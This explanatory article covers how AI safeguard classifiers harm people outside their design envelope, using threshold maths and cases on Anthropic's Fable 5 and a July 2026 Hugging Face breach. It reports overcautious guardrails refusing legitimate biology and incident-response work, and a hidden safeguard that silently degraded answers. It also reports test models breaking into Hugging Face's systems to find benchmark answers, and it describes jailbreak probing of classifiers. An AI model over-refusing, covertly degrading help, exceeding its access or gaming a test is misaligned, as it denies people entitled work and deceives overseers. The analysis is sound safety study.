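# When Automatic AI Safeguards Cause Harm Outside the Conditions They Were Designed For

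## What a design envelope is and how a safeguard can do harm outside it

Front airbags have been standard in new American cars since the 1999 model year. Sensors measure how severe an impact is and, above a set level, inflators fill the bag in a fraction of a second. Mueller's *Airbags*, a guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a federal estimate that they had saved 70,059 lives by the end of 2019. But NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010), a review by the US road-safety regulator, attributes more than 290 deaths since 1990 to frontal airbags that inflated in minor or moderate crashes. About two thirds of the dead were passengers, and more than nine in ten of those passengers were infants or children. Engineers had designed the early bags to protect an unbelted adult man of average build in a severe frontal crash. They had not designed for babies in rear-facing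 seats, whose heads were close to the bag and who could be killed by the force that protected an adult.

Developers build similar safeguards into AI systems. Filters keep a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon, scanners report illegal images, and a driverless car's software stops the car when something goes wrong. These safeguards prevent serious harm, but they can also cause it, particularly in situations their designers never tested.

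### Terms

A *safeguard* is an automatic mechanism that blocks, changes or overrides an action to prevent harm. The usual safeguard for a language model is a *guardrail*, a classifier or rule that can block the model's inputs, outputs or actions. A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. The user sees a block as a *refusal*, whether it came from the guardrail or the model itself.

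A safeguard's *design envelope* is the range of inputs and circumstances for which its makers designed and tested it. Car engineers document theirs as the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the standard definition: the operating conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving system, including geography, time of day and road features. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the practice to AI in general. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in a storm, and Khlaaf argued that auditors of other AI systems rarely ask which conditions those systems are safe in. The question is hard even to pose for general-purpose models, because they have too many uses for anyone to assess the risks of all of them.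 Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying individual aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

A design envelope is hard to write down. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts struggle to define one for complex systems, and no list can cover every situation a car may meet. A guardrail's envelope is often whatever its training and test data happened to contain. An input unlike those data is *off-distribution*.

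A safeguard can miss far more violations outside its envelope than inside it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta. On a curated set of violations, it missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which hidden instructions try to hijack an AI agent, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%. Meta built it to recognise harmful content, which is a different problem from detecting hijacked agents. Because wrongful blocks hardly increased, an operator who watched only for complaints from blocked users would not have noticed the failure. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) write in *UNIGUARD* that guardrails trained on single messages also frequently fail when the same harmful intent appears in the log of an agent's actions.

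A *false activation* occurs when a safeguard acts although the danger it guards against is absent. A *missed activation* occurs when the danger is present and the safeguard does not act. The *threshold* is the estimated probability of danger above which the safeguard acts; lowering it produces fewer missed activations and more false ones. The *fallback* is what the system does after the safeguard has acted or withdrawn, such as switching to a weaker model, stopping, or asking a person. People who argue about whether a safeguard is too strict tend to focus on the threshold, though the fallback often determines how much harm a mistake does.

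### Three ways of doing harm

The most familiar way a safeguard can do harm outside its design envelope is by *misreading* a situation, or putting it in the wrong category. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a pupil who asks "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A filter that reacts to the word "bomb" blocks this question about passing an exam. The guardrail in that study still flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set designed to contain such traps. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrails and found that some block far too much while others let a great deal of harmful material through. One of the better balanced, PolyGuard-8B, made each kind of error on a little over 9% of the relevant prompts. Physical safeguards can also misread situations. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes,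 an automatic override acted on faulty sensor data.

A safeguard can also classify a situation exactly as its designers intended and still do harm, because the consequences of blocking are far worse than they assumed. For example, when a classifier stops a model from writing working attack code on an ordinary day, a security researcher it blocks loses some time. During a live break-in, the same block can leave defenders without a tool they need, as incident responders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found in July 2026. A more accurate detector of attack code would not have helped them, because they were asking about attack code.

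Designers usually assume, without saying so, that an error does the same amount of harm in every case within a deployment. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which designs a filter against planted documents in the material an AI system retrieves, states this assumption openly. It treats the harm from an error as depending on the deployment and not on the individual document, which allows a single threshold for all documents. This assumption can fit medicine badly. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what medical chatbots leave out, criticises ordinary tests of excessive refusal for penalising a model equally for declining to tell a joke and for declining to triage a patient. Automatic grading can hide the difference altogether. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reports from the same benchmark that a standard AI judge found no harm from omission in 73% of the responses that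 a physician rated harmful. A developer who tunes a safeguard against such a judge is treating blocking as almost harmless.

The remaining way is *harmful response*, in which the safeguard detects a real danger but its response makes things worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) put guardrails in front of language models and sent them high-risk medical questions. When a guardrail caught a dangerous question, it returned a standard refusal. Without the guardrail, the model would often have declined too, but in a way that fitted the person's circumstances, so adding the guardrail lowered one of the study's scores for answer quality.

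The airbag deaths mostly belong in this category. The sensors detected real crashes and the airbags themselves caused the injuries, so better crash detection would have changed little. Manufacturers instead reduced the force of inflation, starting with the 1998 models, and later added sensors that soften or prevent inflation when a small person or a child seat is in front of the airbag. Much of the remaining reduction in deaths came from parents moving children to the back seat. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later.

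### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a safeguard must either act or not. Let p be the probability of danger, M the harm of a missed activation and F the harm of a false one, and assume for now that acting does no harm when the danger is real. If the safeguard acts, it does harm only when there was no danger, so the expected harm is (1 − p)F. If it does not act, the expected harm is pM. Acting is better when (1 − p)F is less than pM, and rearranging gives

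p > F / (F + M).

The right threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a missed activation is 100 times as bad as a false one (M = 100, F = 1), the safeguard should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If an emergency raises the harm of a false activation to 50 and leaves M unchanged, the threshold rises to 50/150, or about 33%. In normal conditions, blocking a request with a 10% chance of being dangerous has an expected harm of 0.9 and allowing it has an expected harm of 10, so the safeguard should block it. In the emergency, the expected harm of blocking it rises to 45 while that of allowing it stays at 10, so the safeguard should allow it. A safeguard whose threshold stays at 1% will keep blocking every request with a probability of danger between 1% and 33%, and each of those blocks will do more harm than good on average, even if the safeguard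 estimates the probability perfectly.

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace the formula's medical use to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost fifty years earlier. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to an AI system that helps allocate donated kidneys. Doctors change their thresholds all the time without writing anything down. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) notes that they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

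Thresholds can differ from case to case within one deployment, as Elkan (2001) showed with card payments in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank 20 dollars, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank 20 dollars by annoying the customer. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. It should therefore refuse a 50-dollar payment only if the chance of fraud exceeds about 23%. For a 1,000-dollar payment the threshold is about 4%, so the bank is right to refuse many large payments that are almost certainly honest.

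Harmful response needs one more term, and the medical version of the formula has a place for it. Let A be the harm that remains, or that the safeguard itself does, when it acts and the danger was real. The threshold becomes

p > F / (F + M − A).

With M = 100, F = 1 and A = 0, the threshold is the familiar 1%. If the response prevents only a tenth of the harm, so that A = 90, the threshold rises to about 9%. If A exceeds M, acting is the worse choice even when danger is certain. Elkan treats this kind of reversal as a violation of a "reasonableness" condition. When the condition is violated, one of the two decisions is always best and the classifier's output makes no difference. A designer who has never measured A cannot tell whether it exceeds M for a given safeguard.

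### Rare dangers and false activations

All of this assumes that p is known. When the danger is rare, people can badly misjudge p even with a good classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
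| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

It makes 99 correct activations and 9,999 false ones. About 1% of its flags are right.

Whether the classifier does more good than harm depends on M and F. With M = 100 and F = 1, blocking every flagged request prevents 9,900 units of harm and causes 9,999, so this apparently excellent classifier does slightly more harm than good. To do more good than harm, it needs a missed activation to be more than 101 times as bad as a false one. That is plausible for some risks. If a single missed request might help someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people, preventing that matters far more than irritating 9,999 users, and a developer can reasonably accept a classifier that is nearly always wrong when it acts. If the classifier guards against something much milder, or if some of those 9,999 people badly need an answer, the same error rates are hard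 to defend.

The design envelope also includes the share of requests that are harmful, which is easy to overlook. If the developers tested this classifier on data in which half the requests were harmful, 99% of its flags would be right. In the stream of a million requests, only 1% are right, although its two error rates are the same. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a classifier's probabilities when the share changes, provided nothing else about the data has changed. An attack or a sudden wave of worried users will often break that condition.

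People are poor at making the correction unaided. Nixon and colleagues revisit a study of 553 medical practitioners who widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before a test and after its result. A moderator who looks at a flag from a "99% accurate" system is exposed to the same mistake. And real guardrails are often less accurate than the one in the example: with a false-activation rate of 4%, the million requests would yield about 40,000 false activations. (The 4% measured on XSTest comes from prompts that researchers chose to be confusing, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower.)

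### Failing closed and failing open

Sometimes a safeguard can't reliably judge an action, because the input is strange or one of the safeguard's parts has broken. It *fails closed* if it blocks the action and *fails open* if it lets the action through. Engineers face the same choice when they write down a design envelope. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), one industry standard for cars offers a restrictive mode, which excludes any condition the engineers have not listed, and a permissive mode, which includes unlisted conditions.

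Blocking when unsure means setting the formula's threshold close to zero, which is correct only if F is also close to zero, meaning that blocking does little or no harm. This may be true when a chatbot declines to write a rude poem, but it is false when a patient needs to know whether to go to hospital tonight. The assumption is also less reliable when a classifier is unsure, because the unusual inputs that confuse it may come from unusual circumstances in which nobody has estimated F.

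Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give the objection a mathematical basis. They prove that if a language model can produce any finite string of symbols, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only when some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For many policies, no such algorithm exists. For example, any guard that stops all programs that would perform a harmful action when run must also block infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem counts strings and sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in practice, and it does not apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length, so it does not show that guardrails are useless. Amer and colleagues conclude only that developers cannot presume that the outputs they withhold are harmless to withhold, because those outputs may include a warning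 or a remedy. They offer this as a possibility and do not claim to have caught a particular filter withholding one.

Failing open is also dangerous, at least equally so when someone is trying to get past the safeguard. If a guardrail passes whatever it does not recognise, an attacker only has to produce an unfamiliar input, and a low average error rate on ordinary traffic does not protect against that. Existing guardrails already perform poorly under attack. In *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B, the well-balanced guardrail, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of how much harm it catches and how often its flags are right) of only about 15% when judging AI models' written reasoning under prompt attacks.

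Many designs therefore mix the two. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a checkpoint for robots that take commands from a language model. It fails closed for ordinary actions, rejecting them if the mission has expired, a field is missing or the checker has an error. A short list of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or asking a person for help, can stay available under separate rules. The design also forbids the robot from carrying out an unchecked command when the checker crashes, a fallback that is easy to create by accident. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on decades of aviation and aerospace engineering for the general lesson that designers should assume the system will fail and show that they know how to prevent harm when it does.

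A safeguard has two other options besides a flat yes or no. In *stepping back*, it reduces or gives up its authority because its checks indicate that it has become unreliable. In *deferral*, it passes the uncertain decision to a person or a stronger system. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* penalizes its filter for every case it escalates so that the filter cannot escalate everything. If the reviewer always decides correctly and each review adds a loss of D, deferral beats deciding either way when D is smaller than both pM and (1 − p)F. It is most useful at the threshold, where those two quantities are equal. With M = 100 and F = 1, they are both about 0.99 there, so a review is worthwhile only if it does less harm than a false activation, which is a minor nuisance. When the emergency raises F to 50, they are both about 33, and a review can be worthwhile even if D is fairly large. Reviewers take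 time, however. If the safeguard keeps blocking while a case waits in the queue, the delay is part of D, and in an emergency an hour's delay may do nearly as much harm as a refusal.

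## Claude Fable 5: classifiers tuned to block too much

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with guardrails that Anthropic knew would block many harmless requests. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes them as "still stricter than would be ideal". Developers rarely disclose whether they have chosen to block too much or too little. Because Anthropic did, and has retuned the classifiers several times since, Fable 5 is a good case for studying what harm a deliberately low blocking threshold does, and to whom.

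### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic runs the classifiers as separate AI systems alongside Fable 5, and at launch it described three sets. The cybersecurity classifiers look for attempts to exploit software flaws and for other stages of a break-in, such as surveying a target or moving from one compromised machine to the next. The biology and chemistry classifiers flag most requests in either subject. The third set looks for *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

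When a classifier fires, it stops Fable 5 from answering. In Anthropic's own apps, the request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, at that time the company's next most capable model, and the app tells the user which model replied. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Developers have to switch on the fallback to get an answer from Opus 4.8. When a classifier fires by mistake, an app user therefore still gets an answer from a strong model, but an API user may get no answer.

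### Why Anthropic made the classifiers so broad

Much advanced work in security and biology is *dual use*, meaning that the same request can come from someone doing good or someone doing harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier cannot fully separate the two groups, however accurately it interprets a request, because it evaluates the request and not the person who sent it.

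For earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer trusts that approach, partly because its models have become much better at real scientific problems. Without special training for the task, Mythos 5 outperformed dedicated protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need such predictions, which might also help someone design a dangerous virus. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological weapon, but was much less sure of this than for previous models.

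Anthropic also expected determined people to try to *jailbreak* the system by finding prompts that get past its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's response, a "safety margin". Anthropic knowingly sets the classifiers to fire on requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour is usually harmless or borderline and the most dangerous material stays blocked. In the threshold formula, the margin is a low threshold, justified because the harm of a missed activation is very large and because an attacker can lower the classifier's estimate of p by disguising the request. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

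The classifiers also blocked too much partly because Anthropic wanted to release the model soon, and a broad classifier takes less time to build than a precise one. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8.

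There is good evidence that the classifiers stop most of what Anthropic built them to stop. With the fallback switched off, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. In over 1,000 hours of testing, bug bounty participants found no *universal* jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards were absent. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

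### What "under 5% of sessions" measures

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct activations, so it is not a false-activation rate. It is also a share of sessions rather than requests, so a session in which the classifier blocked one message out of fifty counts the same as one in which it blocked all fifty.

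The figure puts a rough ceiling on how often the classifiers fire in harmless sessions. Suppose they fire in 50,000 of 1,000,000 sessions. If 100 sessions were dangerous and the classifiers caught them all, the other 49,900 activations were false, and 4.99% of harmless sessions had one. If 20,000 sessions were dangerous and the classifiers caught them all, the share falls to about 3%. Dangerous sessions are presumably rare, so the rate for harmless sessions is probably not far below the published one, and nearly all the activations are probably false.

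But this is an average over everyone, and the activations are concentrated in a few subjects. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers fired in all of those and no others, Anthropic could truthfully report a rate of 4% even though every biologist was blocked in every session. The average may also fall without the classifiers improving, because a biologist who gives up and opens Opus 4.8 directly no longer adds to the count of blocked Fable sessions.

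### Harmless requests that the classifiers blocked

Examples appeared within days. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) shows the app switching to the weaker model on basic questions about cancer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered a downgrade, although Fable 5 was answering it normally by publication. In August Anthropic confirmed that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that legitimate users would find this frustrating.

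Professional biologists could hardly use Fable 5 for their work. Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of tasks, flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

Anthropic drew finer distinctions for security work, and published them when the model returned in July after a suspension.

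| Category | Examples | Anthropic's intention for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Block until it can confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
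| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

A security researcher can thus trigger a false activation in every row except perhaps the top one, but Anthropic counts only some of these as errors. A penetration tester whose client has authorised the work poses no danger, but Anthropic intends to block that person anyway because the classifier cannot check the authorisation. In the later system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defined false positives as blocks on uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so blocking the tester does not count towards the false-positive rate. A developer can lower such a rate by making its classifier more accurate or by widening the list of uses it intends to block.

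### How evaluators scored a blocked answer

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares how organisations that rank AI models handled tasks that Fable 5 did not answer. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, counted Opus 4.8's answers as if Fable 5 had given them. Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, mostly science questions, and Fable 5 still came first.

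Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered whatever the classifiers had blocked and one in which every block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method, which put it in second place, and 55.56% by the second, which put it 94th.

The gap of about 38 percentage points consists of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The classifiers had kept Fable 5 from answering at least 38% of what is effectively a university science exam. An app user would hardly have noticed, because the weaker model answered most of the blocked questions correctly. The classifiers made the same mistakes in both sets of scores, and the fallback alone raised the ranking from 94th to second.

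The average hid the problem here too. Fable 5's score on the whole Vals AI index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when blocks counted as failures. A customer choosing a model by that score would have had no warning that Fable 5 was nearly useless for biology through an API without the fallback.

Opus 4.8, the weaker model, is a poorer substitute for Fable 5 on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards handed some or all of the work to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8%. The first two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole difference between them, but a lower pass rate is what one would expect after a switch to a weaker model.

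Notifying users of a switch also proved difficult. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had been testing. A notice that works for a person reading a chat window can easily go unread when software sends the request. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that when Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. Within a day, an outside benchmark showed that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

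### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one more safeguard, meant to hinder people who used the model to develop rival frontier language models. It covered requests about topics such as software for training a model across many machines and the design of AI chips. The original system card, which Willison (2026) excerpted the day after the launch, disclosed that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 answered flagged requests itself instead of passing them to another model, but less capably than it could have.

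thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods from the same card. Anthropic could modify the prompt, so that the model received different text from what the user had written. It could apply steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a small trained adjustment to the model. Anthropic estimated in the card that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

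The stated purpose was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also competes with those developers, so its commercial interest and its safety argument supported the same policy, and outsiders could not tell which had shaped a particular answer.

The reaction was hostile. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. By 11 June Anthropic had rewritten the relevant passages of the system card and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in the other areas. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic said it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could aim one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. It said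 a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that the visible version would produce more false positives until the classifiers improved.

The worry about probing is justified, because an attacker who sees a block learns that the wording failed and can adjust it and try again. Anthropic's own robustness test works this way: an attacking model gets 400 calls to the guarded model, is told when it has been blocked, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. To withstand that kind of search, a classifier must also block requests similar to the dangerous ones, and those come mostly from honest people. Hiding the safeguard slows the search, though a competent AI laboratory could presumably still notice that Fable 5 gave strangely poor advice on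 training models.

Even so, Anthropic was right to reverse the decision, because hiding the safeguard made each false activation much worse. A researcher who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, and might lose only minutes, but one who unknowingly receives degraded advice may build on it and could easily lose days to a flawed training run. If, as a made-up example, a hidden false activation does 20 times as much harm as a visible one, the visible safeguard can fire falsely up to 20 times as often before it does more harm in total.

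Hidden errors are also hard to correct. Anthropic promised in the original card to keep improving the precision of its detection, but affected users could not report mistakes they could not see, and nobody outside the company could check the 0.03% figure. Anyone doing machine-learning work who got a bad answer from Fable 5 also had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. That doubt affected far more people than the safeguard did, and a visible notice largely removes it.

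### Retuning from June to November

The first change after the reversal made the classifiers stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded to their report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the change inconvenienced ordinary programmers and prevented very little harm, although it did help to bring the model back.

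In August Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. It consulted experts, rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to include detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained it on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing, and Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Unless the new version misses more dangerous requests than those checks showed, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 can safely answer. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

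Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and revised cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a two-stage check. A *probe*, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The second model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account.

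The new rules let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code while defenders usually have it. To measure the effect on harmless work, Anthropic sampled real security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's had, but more than Opus 5's did. Although the classifiers had become more precise, Anthropic again set a lower threshold for blocking to leave a wider margin, this time because the new model was better at hacking.

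Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives a cleaner measurement, because the two have identical weights and any difference between their scores must come from the safeguards or chance. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line work, paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic attributed in a footnote to cybersecurity safeguards firing on unrelated tasks. The safeguards probably interrupted a larger share of tasks than that, since the fallback model can solve some of the interrupted ones.

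The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Like the 85% in August, this is a relative reduction, and neither figure measures how often Fable still blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards remain, and refers organisations to its verification programmes if the safeguards obstruct their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that even approved users may still have permitted work blocked.

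### The case for starting strict

Anthropic's main defence of releasing an overcautious Fable 5 in June is that it estimates refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Most users never ask about virology, and they got a better model in the meantime. Biologists kept access to Opus 4.8, so they were no worse off on launch day than the day before.

The two kinds of error also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. Anthropic can retrain a classifier that blocks too much, as it did within two months, but it cannot take back help it has given to someone building a biological weapon. When a developer does not yet know how well its classifier works, it makes sense to start by blocking too much. Real use then gives the developer a record of the harmless requests people actually send, which it lacked before the launch. Partly for this purpose,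 Anthropic required all traffic on the model to be retained for 30 days. Because of this requirement, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of abstract reasoning, since it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

The argument assumes that users can wait for the classifiers to be retuned without much harm, which was truer for some users than for others. Someone with a question about proteins loses almost nothing by switching to Opus 4.8. A drug developer may lose months of the best available help, and a security team in the middle of an attack, like the one at Hugging Face that July, cannot wait for the next retuning. The argument also assumes that the developer will loosen the safeguard afterwards. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to do so, because every needless block annoyed a paying customer who could see that it had happened. A developer whose safeguard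 fails silently, or whose users cannot go elsewhere, would be under much less pressure.

When deciding how far to loosen a classifier, a developer hears complaints from blocked users but nothing from people who have slipped past it. A developer that relies on these complaints will tend to loosen the classifier too far unless it keeps attacking its own safeguard as hard as it did before launch. Anthropic has continued to run such tests, and as of the Fable 5.1 system card it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, Opus 4.8, so the attackers obtained only what anyone could have got from that model.

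## Hugging Face, July 2026: defenders locked out during a breach

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models were taking an internal test of hacking ability and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's database. They gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before it knew whose models were responsible. It found no sign of tampering with its public models.

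To investigate the breach, Hugging Face's security team turned to some of the strongest AI models on the market, including Claude Fable. Fable had returned to general use on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

### What the models refused

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the breach. The responders then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They needed a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoy activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log material to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, code for exploiting software flaws, and traces of the channels the intruder used to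 control its tools.

Hugging Face did not name the models in that disclosure, published on 16 July, but did so in a technical timeline on 27 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the team had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in The Batch, names the same two models. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is *open-weight*, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so the responders could use it without a provider's guardrail.

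The blocks were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, which counts log analysis and incident response as benign work. But a request to analyse this log consisted largely of attack material, which the classifiers are designed to catch.

Sending a log in bulk makes a block much more likely. Suppose a classifier objects to 1 event in 100 and blocks any request that contains such an event. If these events are spread at random and the responders send 100 events at a time, about 63% of their requests will fail, because the chance that all 100 events are acceptable is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 10 events per request, fewer than 10% will fail, but the model then receives the attack in small fragments, which makes it harder to connect one step with the next. The real log presumably had a much higher share of objectionable events, because most of it recorded an attack.

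Even a partial refusal could cause an analysis to miss the worst of an intrusion. A classifier tends to block the passages that look most like an attack, which are often the ones an investigator most needs to understand. Attackers can exploit this by planting text that provokes refusals, as some have done against code scanners.

Fable's usual fallback to Opus 4.8 would probably not have helped, because an Opus model was refusing the work too.

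### What the block cost

Hugging Face gave no figure in its disclosure for the time or money it lost. It wrote that it had done "in hours what would usually take days", but this compares analysis with AI to analysis by hand. It reflects the time responders saved once they had a model that would do the work, and doesn't include the time they spent on models that would not.

The block probably delayed the team by hours. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and by then it had reconstructed the timeline. The failed attempt, the switch and the new analysis therefore took about four days at most.

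Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, reports that Hugging Face also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The team could not tell test code the intruder had left behind from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an attacker's presence. A more permissive model might have helped the team distinguish them, but there is no evidence that the blocked requests caused the rebuild.

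The block also did not delay detection. Hugging Face reports that its monitoring system detected the attack, and it mentions using GLM-5.2 only for the analysis that followed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, instead says the company used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack.

So the measured harm is small, and the case matters mainly because it could easily have gone worse. Responders use the reconstruction to decide which credentials to revoke and which machines to distrust. While they wait for it, an intruder can keep using any credential that still works. Hugging Face also had unusual advantages, because its business includes hosting open-weight models and it had the staff and hardware to run a very large one at short notice. Most companies would have had to read 17,000 log entries by hand.

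### Why the classifier could not tell who was asking

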